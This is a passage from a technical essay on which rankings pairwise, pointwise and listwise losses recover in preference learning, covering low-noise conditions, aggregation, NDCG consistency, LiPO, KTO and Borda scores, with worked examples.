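$$D_{ik}\ \ge\ D_{ij}+D_{jk}.$$

If people prefer $i$ to $j$ and $j$ to $k$, their preference for $i$ over $k$ is at least as strong as those two preferences combined. This rules out cycles, and sorting the responses by majority vote gives the best order. Any reasonable method should find that order.

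Their Theorem 2 shows that convex pairwise losses can still fail. It covers losses of the form

$$\sum_{i\neq j}h(Y_{ij})\,\varphi(s_i-s_j),$$

where $Y_{ij}$ is now the weight in one judgment, $\varphi$ is convex and $h(0)=0$. The logistic and hinge losses both have this form. Theorem 3 extends the result to losses with margins, which ask for a lead that depends on the strength of the preference:

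$$\sum_{i,j:\,Y_{ij}>0}\varphi\big(s_i-s_j-h(Y_{ij})\big).$$

For every loss of either kind, there is some low-noise population on which the wrong order attains the minimum.

In an example from the proof of Theorem 3, 25 of every 100 comparisons are between responses 1 and 2, and 1 wins them all. One is between 2 and 3, and 2 wins it. The other 74 are between 1 and 3, and 1 wins 50 of them. The net weights are 25, 1 and 26, so the low-noise condition just holds and the right order is 1, 2, 3. Duchi and colleagues show that convex losses fail on data like these if 2 and 3 are compared fewer than 24 × 25/(50 + 25) = 8 times in 100. The logistic fit scores 3 about 2.5 higher than 2, although 2 wins every comparison between them, because 3 beats 1 about a third of the time and 2 never does.

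### One score has to serve every pair

This is consistent with the logistic loss's success with two responses, because in a longer list each response's single score must fit several pairs at once.

In *Consistent Multilabel Ranking through Univariate Loss Minimization*, Dembczyński, Kotłowski and Hüllermeier (2012) attribute a similar failure in ranking labels, such as the possible tags for a photograph, to the nonlinear transformation that a convex pairwise loss applies to each difference between two labels' scores. Because every label takes part in several differences, a label's best score depends on the data for all the other pairs. They prove that logistic and exponential losses on one label at a time avoid the problem. Consistent losses also exist for graded ratings of responses.

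Letting the model learn more than one number per item can also help. *Quantifying Learning Guarantees for Convex but Inconsistent Surrogates* (2018) describes a quadratic loss for a measure of search quality. For $r$ items, the loss is consistent if the model learns $r(r+1)/2$ numbers, but if it learns just $r$, the loss is consistent only under low noise.

An example with very uneven numbers of comparisons illustrates the conflict. Response 1 beats 2 in 60 per cent of their comparisons. Responses 2 and 3 are compared 10 times as often as 1 and 2, and 2 always wins. Responses 1 and 3 are compared 1,000 times as often as 1 and 2, and 1 wins 50.6 per cent of the time.

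| Pair | Units | Share won by the first | Net weight | Best gap for this pair alone | Fitted gap | Fitted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 60% | 0.2 | 0.41 | −2.83 | 5.6% |
| 2 and 3 | 10 | 100% | 10 | no limit | 2.86 | 94.6% |
| 1 and 3 | 1,000 | 50.6% | 12 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 50.7% |

The low-noise condition holds, since 12 exceeds 0.2 + 10, and the right order is 1, 2, 3. But the logistic fit gives 2, 1, 3. The 1,000 units of comparisons between 1 and 3 give them almost equal scores, while the 10 units between 2 and 3 put 2 well above 3 and therefore well above 1. Only the single unit of direct comparisons between 1 and 2 favors putting 1 above 2.

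The best-fitting scores must reproduce each response's total wins, so we can check the fit by comparing totals. In the data, response 2 wins 0.4 units against response 1 and 10 against response 3, for a total of 10.4. The fitted shares predict 0.94 and 9.46, which also add up to 10.4. Response 1 wins 506.6 units in both the data and the fit.

This mistake barely raises the target loss, since the right order contradicts 494.4 units of judgments and the fitted order contradicts 494.6. Inconsistency means only that the excess never disappears, and the excess can be small. A mistake about 1 and 2 adds little to the target loss because annotators seldom compared them, but a policy may have to choose between those two all the time. With $\beta=1$, the fitted gap multiplies the odds of 2 over 1 by about 17. The log-odds of the direct vote would have multiplied the odds of 1 over 2 by 1.5.

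### Even coverage protects the order, under the condition

The logistic fit does get the order right in a low-noise population if annotators compare all the pairs equally often. The fitted scores then rank responses by their total wins, which is also the order of their Borda scores. Every response takes part in the same number of comparisons, so ranking by wins is the same as ranking by net wins,

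$$N_i=\sum_{k\ne i}D_{ik}.$$

It remains to show that if a majority prefers $i$ to $j$, then $N_i>N_j$. Take any third response $k$.

- If $j$ beats $k$, the condition gives $D_{ik}\ge D_{ij}+D_{jk}>D_{jk}$.
- If $k$ beats $i$, the condition applies to the chain from $k$ through $i$ to $j$. It gives $D_{kj}\ge D_{ki}+D_{ij}>D_{ki}$, and reversing the signs gives $D_{ik}>D_{jk}$.
- If neither happens, then $D_{ik}\ge 0\ge D_{jk}$.

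So $i$ does at least as well as $j$ against every other response, and it beats $j$ directly. Its net wins are therefore higher, so the fit ranks it above $j$.

These steps don't rely on equal coverage. In a low-noise population, net wins give the right order whatever the counts. In the example, they are 12.2, 9.8 and −22. Equal coverage is needed only to make the logistic fit agree with net wins. Some convex losses on pairs return net wins, including one that is linear in the score differences and adds a squared penalty on the scores to keep them finite. *Quantifying Learning Guarantees for Convex but Inconsistent Surrogates* credits Duchi and colleagues with proving a regularised linear loss consistent under low noise. Theorem 2 doesn't apply to that loss because of the penalty.

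Counting net wins is not obviously better, though, because a response can collect more of them just by appearing more often. The logistic fit corrects for this, which is normally a reason to prefer it.

The low-noise condition is also stricter than its name suggests. With even coverage, data from a Bradley–Terry model with three different utilities never meet it. For example, if A beats B 73 per cent of the time and B beats C 73 per cent of the time, A beats C 88 per cent of the time under the model. The net shares (wins minus losses) are 0.46, 0.46 and 0.76. The condition fails because 0.76 is less than 0.46 + 0.46 = 0.92. The logistic fit still orders these responses correctly, but only because the data follow the Bradley–Terry model.

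In the example with 1,011 units, the condition held only because of the lopsided counts. If annotators compared the three pairs equally often and voted as before, the net shares would be 0.2, 1 and 0.012, and the condition would fail badly. The logistic fit would still put 2 above 1, by 0.43 instead of 2.83. Comparing the pairs equally often makes the error much smaller here but does not remove it. In *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020) likewise find that models fitted to comparisons do not always follow the majority.

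For preference tuning, it therefore matters where the pairs come from. Splitting a full ranking into all its pairs, as InstructGPT's developers did, covers each list evenly, but when pairs are collected separately, coverage depends on how the developer samples them. Suppose a developer has compared two old models thousands of times and a new model only occasionally, mostly against the weaker of the two. The scores then depend heavily on indirect evidence, and the few direct comparisons with the stronger model do little to correct them.

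A developer who knows how often each pair was compared could give every pair equal total weight in the loss. This gives the same fit as even coverage would, but the rarest pairs then contribute as much as the most common ones, despite their greater sampling noise. Weighting cannot fill in pairs that nobody compared. A neural network fills these gaps by generalising from other prompts, but Mohri (2026) proves in *Mind the Gap* that standard surrogate losses lose their guarantees for such models, even on the pairwise target.

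### Aggregating judgments before fitting

Duchi and colleagues' remedy is to combine many judgments about the same query first, and to fit the scores to the result. If $\bar Y_{ij}$ is the average weight for $i$ over $j$ after combining, they propose the loss

$$\sum_{i\ne j}\max(\bar Y_{ij}-\bar Y_{ji},\,0)\,\varphi(s_i-s_j).$$

For each pair, only the majority's preference now contributes to the loss. If the majority preferences contain no cycle, all the terms can be small at once. The loss is then consistent for any convex, non-increasing $\varphi$ that slopes downwards at zero, even without the low-noise condition.

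The order of the two steps is essential. With only one judgment per query, taking the maximum changes nothing, and averaging over queries gives the ordinary pairwise loss.

This version recovers the order but not the utility differences. In the example, its terms have weights 0.2, 10 and 12, and all of them favour the order 1, 2, 3. With the logistic $\varphi$, the loss keeps falling as the gaps between the scores widen, so no finite scores minimise it. A policy trained on these scores with the KL penalty would drift towards giving response 1 every time, although 40 per cent of annotators prefer 2 to 1.

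Real data contain a finite number of judgments per query, say $n_q$. Duchi and colleagues therefore choose a group size $k$ and average the loss over every possible group of $k$ judgments. Write $f(q)$ for the scores and $a$ for the rule that combines a group:

$$\binom{n_q}{k}^{-1}\sum_{i_1<\dots<i_k}\varphi\big(f(q),\,a(Y_{i_1},\dots,Y_{i_k})\big).$$

Statisticians call an average of this form a U-statistic. Cutting the data into separate batches would be simpler, but the result would depend on which judgments shared a batch. 100 judgments can form about 17 trillion groups of 10, so in practice the training procedure draws groups at random. Larger groups come closer to the population's preferences but make the estimate noisier. For a fixed set of scoring functions, the method converges if the group size $k$ grows without limit but more slowly than the square root of the sample size. The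 proof also assumes a limit on how much of the traffic comes from rare queries.

Tests of the method used 10,000 Bing searches, each with about 100 results, and between 200,000 and 1.6 million comparisons simulated from the results' relevance ratings. The ordinary logistic loss ranked the results better when groups were small, but aggregation did better with larger groups, and its advantage grew with the amount of data.

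This supports the theorems less than it appears to. The simulated votes followed the Bradley–Terry model and every pair was equally likely to come up, so a logistic fit with unrestricted scores would have found the right order with unlimited data. But the scores had to be linear in 136 features of each result, and the advantage of aggregation presumably came from that restriction or from the finite sample.

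Aggregation also leaves open which summary of the votes to use. Duchi and colleagues say that it is up to the statistician to choose one that reflects the population's judgments. For the example with 1,011 units, the choice decides the order:

| Summary of the votes | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net wins | 12.2 | 9.8 | −22 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Average share of votes against each rival | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 2, 1, 3 |
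| Cheng and Duchi's standing | 1.98 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1, 3, 2 |

Cheng and Duchi's rule ranks 3 above 2, though 2 always beats 3. Almost all of 1's defeats come from 3, because 1 and 3 were compared so often, and the rule gives 3 nearly full credit for those defeats. If every pair were compared equally often, the same rule would rank them 1, 2, 3.

Their remedy nevertheless shows that aggregation can need few judgments. For a list of $k$ responses, they collect at least $k$ independent comparisons per prompt, compute the standings within each batch, and fit the scores to those standings by squared error. They leave out batches in which some response never loses. This method is Fisher-consistent for their target, provided every response loses some of the time. Following majorities can take far more judgments. If the true vote is 60 per cent for one response, a panel of 11 annotators picks the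 wrong side about a quarter of the time, and a panel of 101 about 2 per cent of the time. At 50.6 per cent, a panel needs about 19,000 votes to be right 95 per cent of the time.

Preference datasets usually contain one chosen and one rejected response per prompt, according to *Preference Packing* (2026), so most have nothing to aggregate. With $n_q=1$, the U-statistic reduces to the ordinary loss on a single comparison. A full ranking from one annotator doesn't solve this, because it covers every pair with only one vote each. Its top response also never loses, so Cheng and Duchi's method would discard it.

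Cheng and Duchi also consider borrowing labels from the most similar examples. For preference data, this would mean treating votes on similar prompts as votes on the same question, which would work only as well as the measure of similarity. The alternative is to collect repeated labels, but 10,000 judgments that could cover 10,000 prompts once would cover only 100 prompts a hundred times. Cheng and Duchi conclude that raw labels are more efficient when the model can represent the annotators' uncertainty correctly, and that aggregated labels are safer otherwise.

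## What order do pointwise and listwise losses recover?

If annotators rate every response on a list, some simple losses recover the best order whatever distribution the ratings follow. This is possible because each response has an average rating, and averages cannot form a cycle as majority preferences can. But the best order depends on the target, so two consistent losses with different targets can rank the same responses in opposite orders. For some targets, no convex loss is consistent.

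### Gains, discounts and normalisation

Search engineers often judge a ranking by its discounted cumulative gain, or DCG. If an annotator gives response $i$ the rating $\psi_i$ and the ranking puts it in position $r_i$, then

$$\mathrm{DCG}=\sum_i\frac{G(\psi_i)}{\log_2(1+r_i)},\qquad G(\psi)=2^{\psi}-1.$$

The function $G$ converts each rating into a gain. DCG sums these gains, counting the first response's gain in full, the second's at 63 per cent and the third's at half, so mistakes near the top lower the score most. Normalised DCG (NDCG) divides this sum by $Z(\psi)$, the DCG of the best possible order for that annotator's ratings, so a perfect ranking scores 1 for every annotator.

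Averaging over annotators shows which order has the highest expected NDCG. For a fixed order the average is

$$\sum_i\frac{g_i}{\log_2(1+r_i)},\qquad g_i=\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{G(\psi_i)}{Z(\psi)}\right].$$

Suppose $i$ is in position $k$ and $j$ is just below it. Swapping them changes the average by

$$(g_j-g_i)\left(\frac{1}{\log_2(1+k)}-\frac{1}{\log_2(2+k)}\right).$$

The second factor is positive, so the swap helps whenever $g_j$ is larger than $g_i$. The best order therefore sorts the responses by $g_i$, their expected normalised gain. Duchi and colleagues show that a surrogate is Fisher-consistent for NDCG exactly when minimising it forces the scores into this order. The same argument without $Z$ shows that the best order for DCG sorts by $\mathbb{E}[G(\psi_i)]$.

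These orders can differ from the order of mean ratings. Suppose one annotator rates A 1 and B 0, and another rates A 6 and B 10. B has the higher mean, 5 against 3.5. If we divide each annotator's ratings by that annotator's highest rating, A averages 0.8 and B 0.5, so A comes first. NDCG divides by $Z$ instead of the highest rating, and it also puts A first.

Normalising makes sense if the second annotator just uses bigger numbers for the same feelings. If that annotator really cares more, the raw mean is closer to average utility. A loss can't be used to determine which is true, so a developer who picks NDCG as the target is assuming one of the two.

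DCG can disagree with mean ratings even without normalisation, because its gains grow exponentially. Suppose annotators always rate one response 3, and rate another 1 or 4 equally often. The first has the higher mean rating, 3 against 2.5, but its gain is 7 while the second's averages 8. A developer who wants the order of mean ratings can set $G(\psi)=\psi$.

### Regression on ratings

Cossock and Zhang worked on Yahoo's search engine, where human editors graded web pages for each query. Their paper, *Statistical Analysis of Bayes Optimal Subset Ranking*, proves that sorting pages by expected gain maximises expected DCG. Expected squared error is smallest when each page's score equals its expected gain, so regression on gains is consistent for DCG.

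They also bound the damage from imperfect scores. Write $f_i$ for the fitted score, $f_i^{*}$ for the true mean gain and $c_k$ for the discount factor of position $k$. Then

$$\text{DCG shortfall}\ \le\ \Big(2\sum_k c_k^2\Big)^{1/2}\Big(\sum_i (f_i-f_i^{*})^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

For eight responses and the usual discounts, the first factor is about 2.15. If gains lie between 0 and 1 and every score is off by 0.01, the shortfall is at most about 0.06, compared with a maximum possible DCG of about 3.95.

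A loss can recover the right order without recovering the right scores. Cossock and Zhang give the example of the per-response loss $s^4/4-s\psi$, which is smallest when the score $s$ is the cube root of the mean rating. Responses with mean ratings of 1, 8 and 27 would get scores of 1, 2 and 3. The loss is consistent for the order, but a policy trained on those scores under the KL penalty would treat the gaps between adjacent responses as equal, although the mean ratings differ by 7 and 19.

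The bound weights all errors equally, though some matter more. In another of their examples, two items have a mean gain of 1, a third has a mean gain of 0, and only the top two positions count. An error on the third item can do twice as much harm as an equal error on either of the first two, because overrating it can push it above both. They therefore propose a regression that fits the best items closely and penalises poor ones only for scoring too high. Yahoo used a variation of it in its search engine. The same asymmetry applies when a system samples twenty responses and shows the user the top-scored one, because overrating a bad response can put it in front of the user, while underrating it does no harm.

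Another of their variants subtracts a free constant from each list:

$$\min_b\sum_i (s_i+b-\psi_i)^2.$$

This would fix the earlier problem with regression on implicit rewards, where $Z(x)$ did not cancel, because the constant $b$ absorbs it. In the population limit, differences between implicit rewards then equal differences between mean ratings. Unlike the logistic loss on comparisons, this version recovers average utility differences when annotators disagree, provided their ratings are utilities on a common scale.

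### Softmax losses and ListMLE

A common listwise loss turns the scores into probabilities and compares them with weights $w_i$ that come from the ratings:

$$L_{\text{softmax}}=-\sum_i w_i\log\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

With unlimited data, the fitted probabilities are proportional to the average weights, so $s_i=\log\mathbb{E}[w_i]$ plus a constant. The order therefore depends on how the developer computes the weights. ListNet, an early listwise method, computes them as $e^{\psi_i}/\sum_j e^{\psi_j}$. Liu and colleagues use $\psi_i/\sum_j\psi_j$, each response's share of the list's total rating.

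| What the loss fits | A | B | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating | 3.5 | 5 | B |
| Mean gain (DCG) | 32 | 511.5 | B |
| Mean normalised gain (NDCG) | 0.53 | 0.48 | A |
| Mean share of total rating | 0.69 | 0.31 | A |
| Mean ListNet weight | 0.37 | 0.63 | B |

A loss that used only the annotators' rankings would tie A and B, since each response is one annotator's favourite.

Ravikumar, Tewari and Yang (2011), in *On NDCG Consistency of Listwise Ranking Methods*, found that several commonly used listwise losses are inconsistent for NDCG. They modified these losses to make them consistent, and the new versions ranked real data better. Such a failure may arise as it does in the table, where ListNet's weights put B first but NDCG requires A. Using $G(\psi_i)/Z(\psi)$ as the weights in the same softmax loss would fix this, because the fitted scores would then order items by their expected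 normalised gains.

Buffoni, Calauzènes and colleagues (2011), in *Learning Scoring Functions with Order-Preserving Losses and Standardized Supervision*, turn this into a general recipe. They call a loss order-preserving if its minimisers always rank items by their average weights. Any such loss becomes consistent for DCG with the weights $G(\psi_i)$, and for NDCG with the weights $G(\psi_i)/Z(\psi)$. Squared error is order-preserving, and so, for suitable convex $\varphi$, is an unusual loss on pairs:

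$$\sum_i w_i\sum_j\varphi(s_i-s_j).$$

This loss compares each response with every other, including those the annotator rated higher, and weights the comparisons by the response's own rating. Averaging over annotators only replaces $w_i$ with its mean. The usual pairwise loss includes a pair only when the annotator rated one response higher than the other, so its average depends on how often each response outranks each of the others. In their tests on search data, the new loss was competitive with existing pairwise losses. This is weaker evidence that consistency matters in practice than Ravikumar and colleagues report.

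ListMLE, the Plackett–Luce likelihood from the first section, uses the annotator's ranking and ignores the size of the ratings. A natural target is the chance of reproducing an annotator's ranking exactly. Buffoni and colleagues note that the known consistency result for this kind of data depends on an assumption about noise. A sufficient condition is that, for any two responses, every ranking that puts a particular one ahead is at least as common as the same ranking with the two swapped, and some are more common. If the fit had those two in the wrong order, swapping their scores would make the more common rankings more likely and the less common ones less likely, so the fit would improve.

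The condition can fail when annotators disagree more deeply. Suppose 40 per cent rank A, B, C, 30 per cent rank B, C, A and 30 per cent rank C, B, A. The most common ranking is A, B, C, but ListMLE produces B, C, A. That is wrong for the whole-ranking target but still reasonable, since 60 per cent of annotators prefer B to A.

### Ratings lose something when a developer turns them into pairs

The simplest rating is a thumbs up or thumbs down. The previous section mentioned that a logistic loss on one label at a time avoids the failure of the pairwise losses, and Dembczyński and colleagues explain why with a simple identity. If $p_i$ is the share of annotators who approve of response $i$, then

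$$P(i\text{ approved},\,j\text{ not})-P(j\text{ approved},\,i\text{ not})=p_i-p_j,$$

because the annotators who approve of both count equally for each side. The order with the fewest misordered pairs therefore depends only on approval rates, even if approval of one response is strongly correlated with approval of another. The net preferences also add up exactly along a chain, so they always meet the low-noise condition from the previous section.

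A developer can still spoil this by pairing each approved response with each rejected one and fitting a pairwise loss. Suppose 50 per cent of annotators approve only of response 1, 30 per cent approve of both 2 and 3, 18 per cent approve only of 2, and 2 per cent approve of none.

| Response | Approval | Pointwise logistic score | Pairwise logistic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0.79 |
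| 2 | 48% | −0.08 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 30% | −0.85 | 0 |

The pairwise fit wrongly ranks response 2 above response 1, while the individual approval rates give the correct order. Everyone who approves of 3 also approves of 2, so 2 never loses to 3, but 1 often does. When an annotator gives two responses the same label, that pair drops out, so coverage is uneven (98 comparisons of 1 with 2 for every 18 of 2 with 3) even though every annotator rated every response.

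### Targets that no convex loss serves

Calauzènes, Usunier and Gallinari prove in *On the (Non-)existence of Convex, Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Ranking* that no convex loss is consistent for the number of misordered pairs when annotators can supply arbitrary comparisons. The result applies to listwise losses too and holds with as few as three responses. Unlike the NP-hardness argument in the previous section, the proof does not assume that P ≠ NP.

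Suppose 20 per cent of annotators rank three responses 1, 2, 3 from best to worst, and 80 per cent say only that 3 is better than 1. The orders 2, 3, 1 and 3, 1, 2 each contradict 0.4 judgments per annotator, and every other order contradicts more. A tiny change in the data could make either order the unique best, so a consistent loss must be able to approach its minimum with scores in either order. If the loss is convex, all the scores on a straight line between the two must come close to the minimum too. Response 3 stays above 1 along the line, while 2 starts above 1 and ends below it. Just before the scores of 1 and 2 meet, both are below the score of 3, so the loss can be arbitrarily close to its minimum with the order 3, 2, 1, which contradicts 0.6 judgments per annotator.

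The same argument rules out two targets for ratings. One is average precision, which takes each relevant item, computes the share of relevant items from the top of the list down to it, and averages these shares. The other is expected reciprocal rank (ERR), which models a user who reads down the list and stops at the first satisfactory item. If the item in position $k$ satisfies the user with probability $R_k$, then

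$$\mathrm{ERR}=\sum_k\frac{1}{k}\,R_k\prod_{j<k}(1-R_j).$$

A response adds little to ERR if the responses above it have probably satisfied the same users. Suppose 60 per cent of users like responses 1 and 2, the other 40 per cent like only response 3, and a response that a user likes satisfies them half the time. The orders 1, 3, 2 and 2, 3, 1 both give the highest ERR, 0.450. Putting 1 and 2 together at the top gives 0.442, and putting 3 first gives 0.400. Both of the best orders alternate between the two groups' tastes, but a straight line from scores that produce one of them to scores that produce the other must pass through scores that produce neither.

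Duchi and colleagues do give a convex loss that is consistent for ERR, but their result assumes that each item's relevance is independent of the others'. The expected value of the product above is then the product of the expected values, so ERR depends only on each item's average chance of satisfying a user, and sorting by that average is best. In the example, responses 1 and 2 each satisfy 30 per cent of users and response 3 satisfies 20 per cent. If these were independent, the order 1, 2, 3 would score 0.438 and beat 1, 3, 2, at 0.426. But the independence assumption fails here because the same users like responses 1 and 2.

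Both theorems are correct but apply to different populations. Independence is plausible if annotators share one taste and make separate errors on each response, but not if their tastes differ, because someone who likes one terse answer will probably like another. Duchi and colleagues call the assumption reasonable when ratings represent the prior relevance of each item, but that case does not cover a population with two tastes.

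*On ranking via sorting by estimated expected utility*, by Calauzènes and Usunier, shows that a target has a consistent convex loss if and only if squared-error regression on some numerical version of the judgments is also consistent for it. A more sophisticated convex loss may allow faster learning from limited data, but it cannot make any more targets achievable in the limit. When suitable numbers exist, the paper's formula sets each response's number to minus the total target loss over all orders that put that response first.

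For Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree, the number assigned to a response can be its distance from the bottom of the annotator's ranking. If annotators rank every response, regression on rank positions therefore sorts responses by average rank, which is the same order as their Borda scores, however much the annotators disagree.

For the remaining targets, a consistent loss has to be non-convex, and training can get stuck. Calauzènes and Usunier drew random distributions of ratings for eight items and looked for orders that no swap of neighbours would improve under ERR. Nearly 70 per cent of the distributions had more than one such order, and some had as many as 23. The best scores can also jump when the population changes slightly. Such jumps would be hard to reproduce with a neural network that gives similar scores to similar prompts.

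### What language-model losses recover

In the LiPO experiments of Liu and colleagues, a reward model trained on human comparisons labelled each response with its average win rate in a list of eight. The policy could only learn the reward model's preferences, however much data they generated this way. If the reward model scored summaries higher just for being long, a consistent loss would recover that preference too.

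Such labels contain almost no noise, because the reward model scores the same pair the same way every time. The pairwise logistic loss and ListMLE therefore no longer have finite minimisers, since they keep falling as the gaps between scores widen, however close the labels are. The table gives the limit of each loss, treating a response's label as fixed, next to the results on Reddit summaries with a 770-million-parameter policy. The win rates are against the dataset's own target summaries, first according to the reward model and then PaLM 2, a separate language model.

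| Loss | Scores in the limit | Wins, reward model | Wins, PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | $\psi$ | 49.4% | 39.9% |
| Pointwise logistic | $\log\frac{\psi}{1-\psi}$ | 64.1% | 49.3% |
| Softmax | $\log\psi$ + constant | 75.4% | 58.6% |
| Pairwise hinge | Order, with gaps of at least 1 | 87.2% | 67.2% |
| Pairwise logistic (DPO) | Order, with unlimited gaps | 88.5% | 67.1% |
| ListMLE | Order, with unlimited gaps | 88.3% | 67.1% |
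| LiPO-λ | Order, with unlimited gaps | 90.6% | 68.3% |

The losses that recover only the order of the scores did best, and those that recover a definite size for each score did worst. Liu and colleagues conclude that pointwise ratings are not enough and that preference information is critical. But squared error may instead have done poorly because it fixes the zero point of the reward. The labels in a list average 0.5, and at their setting of $\beta=0.05$, a response has an implicit reward of 0.5 only if the policy makes it about 22,000 times more likely than the reference model does. A policy could do that for a few memorised responses, but not for typical samples from the reference model. Regression with a free constant for each list avoids this problem, but Liu and colleagues did not test it.

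The measure also favours losses with unlimited gaps, because a policy wins more often by concentrating on the responses the judge likes best, and the size of its preference between two responses doesn't matter. Training to the limit on fixed labels with these losses would override the KL penalty for any $\beta$. In practice training stops long before that, and the team kept the checkpoint with the highest win rate according to the reward model.

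LiPO-λ, the method they recommend, adds a weight to each term of the pairwise logistic loss:

$$\Delta_{ij}=|G(\psi_i)-G(\psi_j)|\cdot\left|\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_i)}-\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_j)}\right|,$$

where $\tau_i$ is the response's position in the policy's current ranking. The second factor is about 20 times larger for positions 1 and 2 than for positions 7 and 8. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that this kind of loss can optimise DCG. That is not a proof of consistency for noisy labels, and the theorems about convex losses do not cover it, because the weights change whenever the scores change order.

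The gain factor does matter when annotators disagree. For two responses, the average weight in favour of $i$ minus the average weight in favour of $j$ is $\mathbb{E}[G(\psi_i)]-\mathbb{E}[G(\psi_j)]$, so the loss puts the response with the higher mean gain first, even if most annotators prefer the other. In the earlier example, two annotators prefer A by 0.1 and one prefers B by 0.9. If they reported those utilities as ratings and $G(\psi)=\psi$, the weighted loss would put B first, in agreement with average utility, whereas DPO puts A first. With three or more responses, the loss is no longer guaranteed to follow mean gain. In the thumbs-up example, all the gain differences equal 1, so the gain factor alone would leave the wrong order unchanged.

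Human raters also preferred LiPO-λ. On Reddit summaries, they chose its output as the best of three 40 per cent of the time, against 19 per cent for DPO and 16 per cent for ListMLE. The lead was smaller in general dialogue, at 27 per cent against 20 per cent for each of the others. The raters compared only outputs, so these results don't test whether the trained policy's implicit rewards match anyone's utilities.

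Only one experiment used labels directly from people, with three human-ranked responses per prompt from the OpenAssistant dataset. LiPO-λ won 27.1 per cent of comparisons with the reference answers and DPO won 25.5 per cent, a difference of two or three of the 155 validation prompts.

InfoNCA also uses the softmax loss, but its weights are proportional to $e^{\psi_i/\alpha}$, where $\psi_i$ is a reward and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the weights favour high rewards. If the rewards are fixed, the limit is $s_i=\psi_i/\alpha$ plus a constant, so the loss recovers the differences between rewards and not just their order. LiPO's softmax test weighted each response by its share of the total rating, so its weak result is little evidence about InfoNCA. A companion loss, NCA, adds a separate logistic term for each response, which also determines whether that response should become more or less likely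 than under the reference model. If the rewards come from a reward model, both losses fit the policy to that model's scores.

Multi-preference optimization (MPO) divides each list of responses into a chosen set and a rejected set and raises the chosen set's share of the total softmax probability. In its simplest form, this loss approaches zero on a list once any one chosen response scores far above every rejected one. Any finer order has to come from additional weights or from other lists that divide the same responses differently.

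Permutative Preference Alignment (PPA) targets NDCG by training on a smooth approximation to it. Calauzènes and Usunier prove that smoothing a ranking target by averaging it over random Plackett–Luce rankings drawn from the scores is consistent for every target they consider, including ERR. PPA smooths the ranking differently, so their theorem does not apply to it directly. If the approximation became exact and training found the best scores, PPA would sort responses by expected normalised gain and put A first in the example with ratings of 1 and 0, and 6 and 10.

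KTO works with a thumbs up or thumbs down on each response. It compares the implicit reward $s$ with a reference point $z$, and its loss is $1-\sigma(s-z)$ for an approved response and $\sigma(s-z)$ for a rejected one, if both kinds have equal weight. With an approval rate of $p$ and $z$ held fixed, the expected loss is

$$p-(2p-1)\,\sigma(s-z).$$

KTO's loss keeps falling as the score rises if the approval rate $p$ is above one half, and as the score drops if $p$ is below one half. Taken one response at a time, KTO therefore recovers only whether the approval rate is above or below 50 per cent. It would push up the scores of responses with 51 and 99 per cent approval alike, whereas the pointwise logistic loss on the same labels would give them scores of 0.04 and 4.6.

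## What does a pairwise loss learn when annotators disagree?

When annotators have different tastes, the pairwise logistic loss ranks responses by Borda score, the chance that a random annotator prefers a response to a randomly drawn alternative. This ranking can differ from the ranking by average utility, and it can change when the developer samples different responses for comparison. No other loss on the same votes reliably recovers average utility, because populations with opposite average utilities can vote identically.

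### Why the fit follows the Borda score

Suppose the developer draws both responses in each comparison independently from one distribution, $\mu$. Write $P(y\succ z)$ for the chance that a random annotator prefers $y$ to $z$, counting a comparison of a response with itself as half a win. The Borda score of $y$ is

$$B(y)=\sum_z\mu(z)\,P(y\succ z).$$

The expected logistic loss, and its slope in the score of $y$, are

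$$L(s)=-\sum_{y,z}\mu(y)\mu(z)\,P(y\succ z)\log\sigma(s_y-s_z),$$

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_y}=\mu(y)\sum_z\mu(z)\big[\sigma(s_y-s_z)-P(y\succ z)\big].$$

At the minimum every slope is zero, so

$$B(y)=\sum_z\mu(z)\,\sigma(s_y-s_z)=f(s_y),\qquad f(t)=\sum_z\mu(z)\,\sigma(t-s_z).$$

The function $f$ is the same for every response and increases with $t$, so one response has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score. The proof doesn't assume that anyone's votes follow the Bradley–Terry model.

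Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved this in *Distributional Preference Learning* for preference tuning with all pairs equally likely. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) gave the more general proof above in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* and traced its central equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

The proof requires unlimited data, an unconstrained score for every response, and a loss minimized at finite scores. The last condition fails if, for example, one response wins all its comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues handle this case by adding a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y s_y^2$. When sampling is uniform, this adds $\lambda s_y$ to an increasing function, which therefore stays increasing. When sampling is uneven, the penalty on each response must be weighted by $\mu(y)$ so that the function is the same for every response.

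Independent sampling is the condition that matters most in practice. A developer who samples nine responses from one model and uses all 36 pairs meets it, because any one pair consists of two independent draws. Always pairing an old model's response with a new model's violates it, because each response is then compared with a different mix of responses and there is no common $f$. Suppose A wins half its comparisons with C, C wins 90 per cent against D, B wins 60 per cent against D, and annotators see no other pairs. B wins a larger share of its comparisons than A does, but the fit puts A ahead of B by 1.8 because C is much stronger than D. Gölz and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the theorem to such data.

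### What a Borda score counts

If annotators make no errors, a response's Borda score is its average percentile. Siththaranjan and colleagues write it as

$$B(y)=\mathbb{E}_i\big[F_i(u_i(y))\big],$$

where $u_i$ is annotator $i$'s utility and $F_i(u)$ is the share of sampled responses that this annotator values below $u$, with ties counting half. Replacing $F_i(u_i(y))$ with $u_i(y)$ would give average utility. The percentile of an annotator's least favourite response is the same whether it is dangerous or just slightly worse than the others.

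The paper illustrates the difference with a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Their votes train the chatbot to mention it less, even though the students who need the money lose far more from this than the other users gain.

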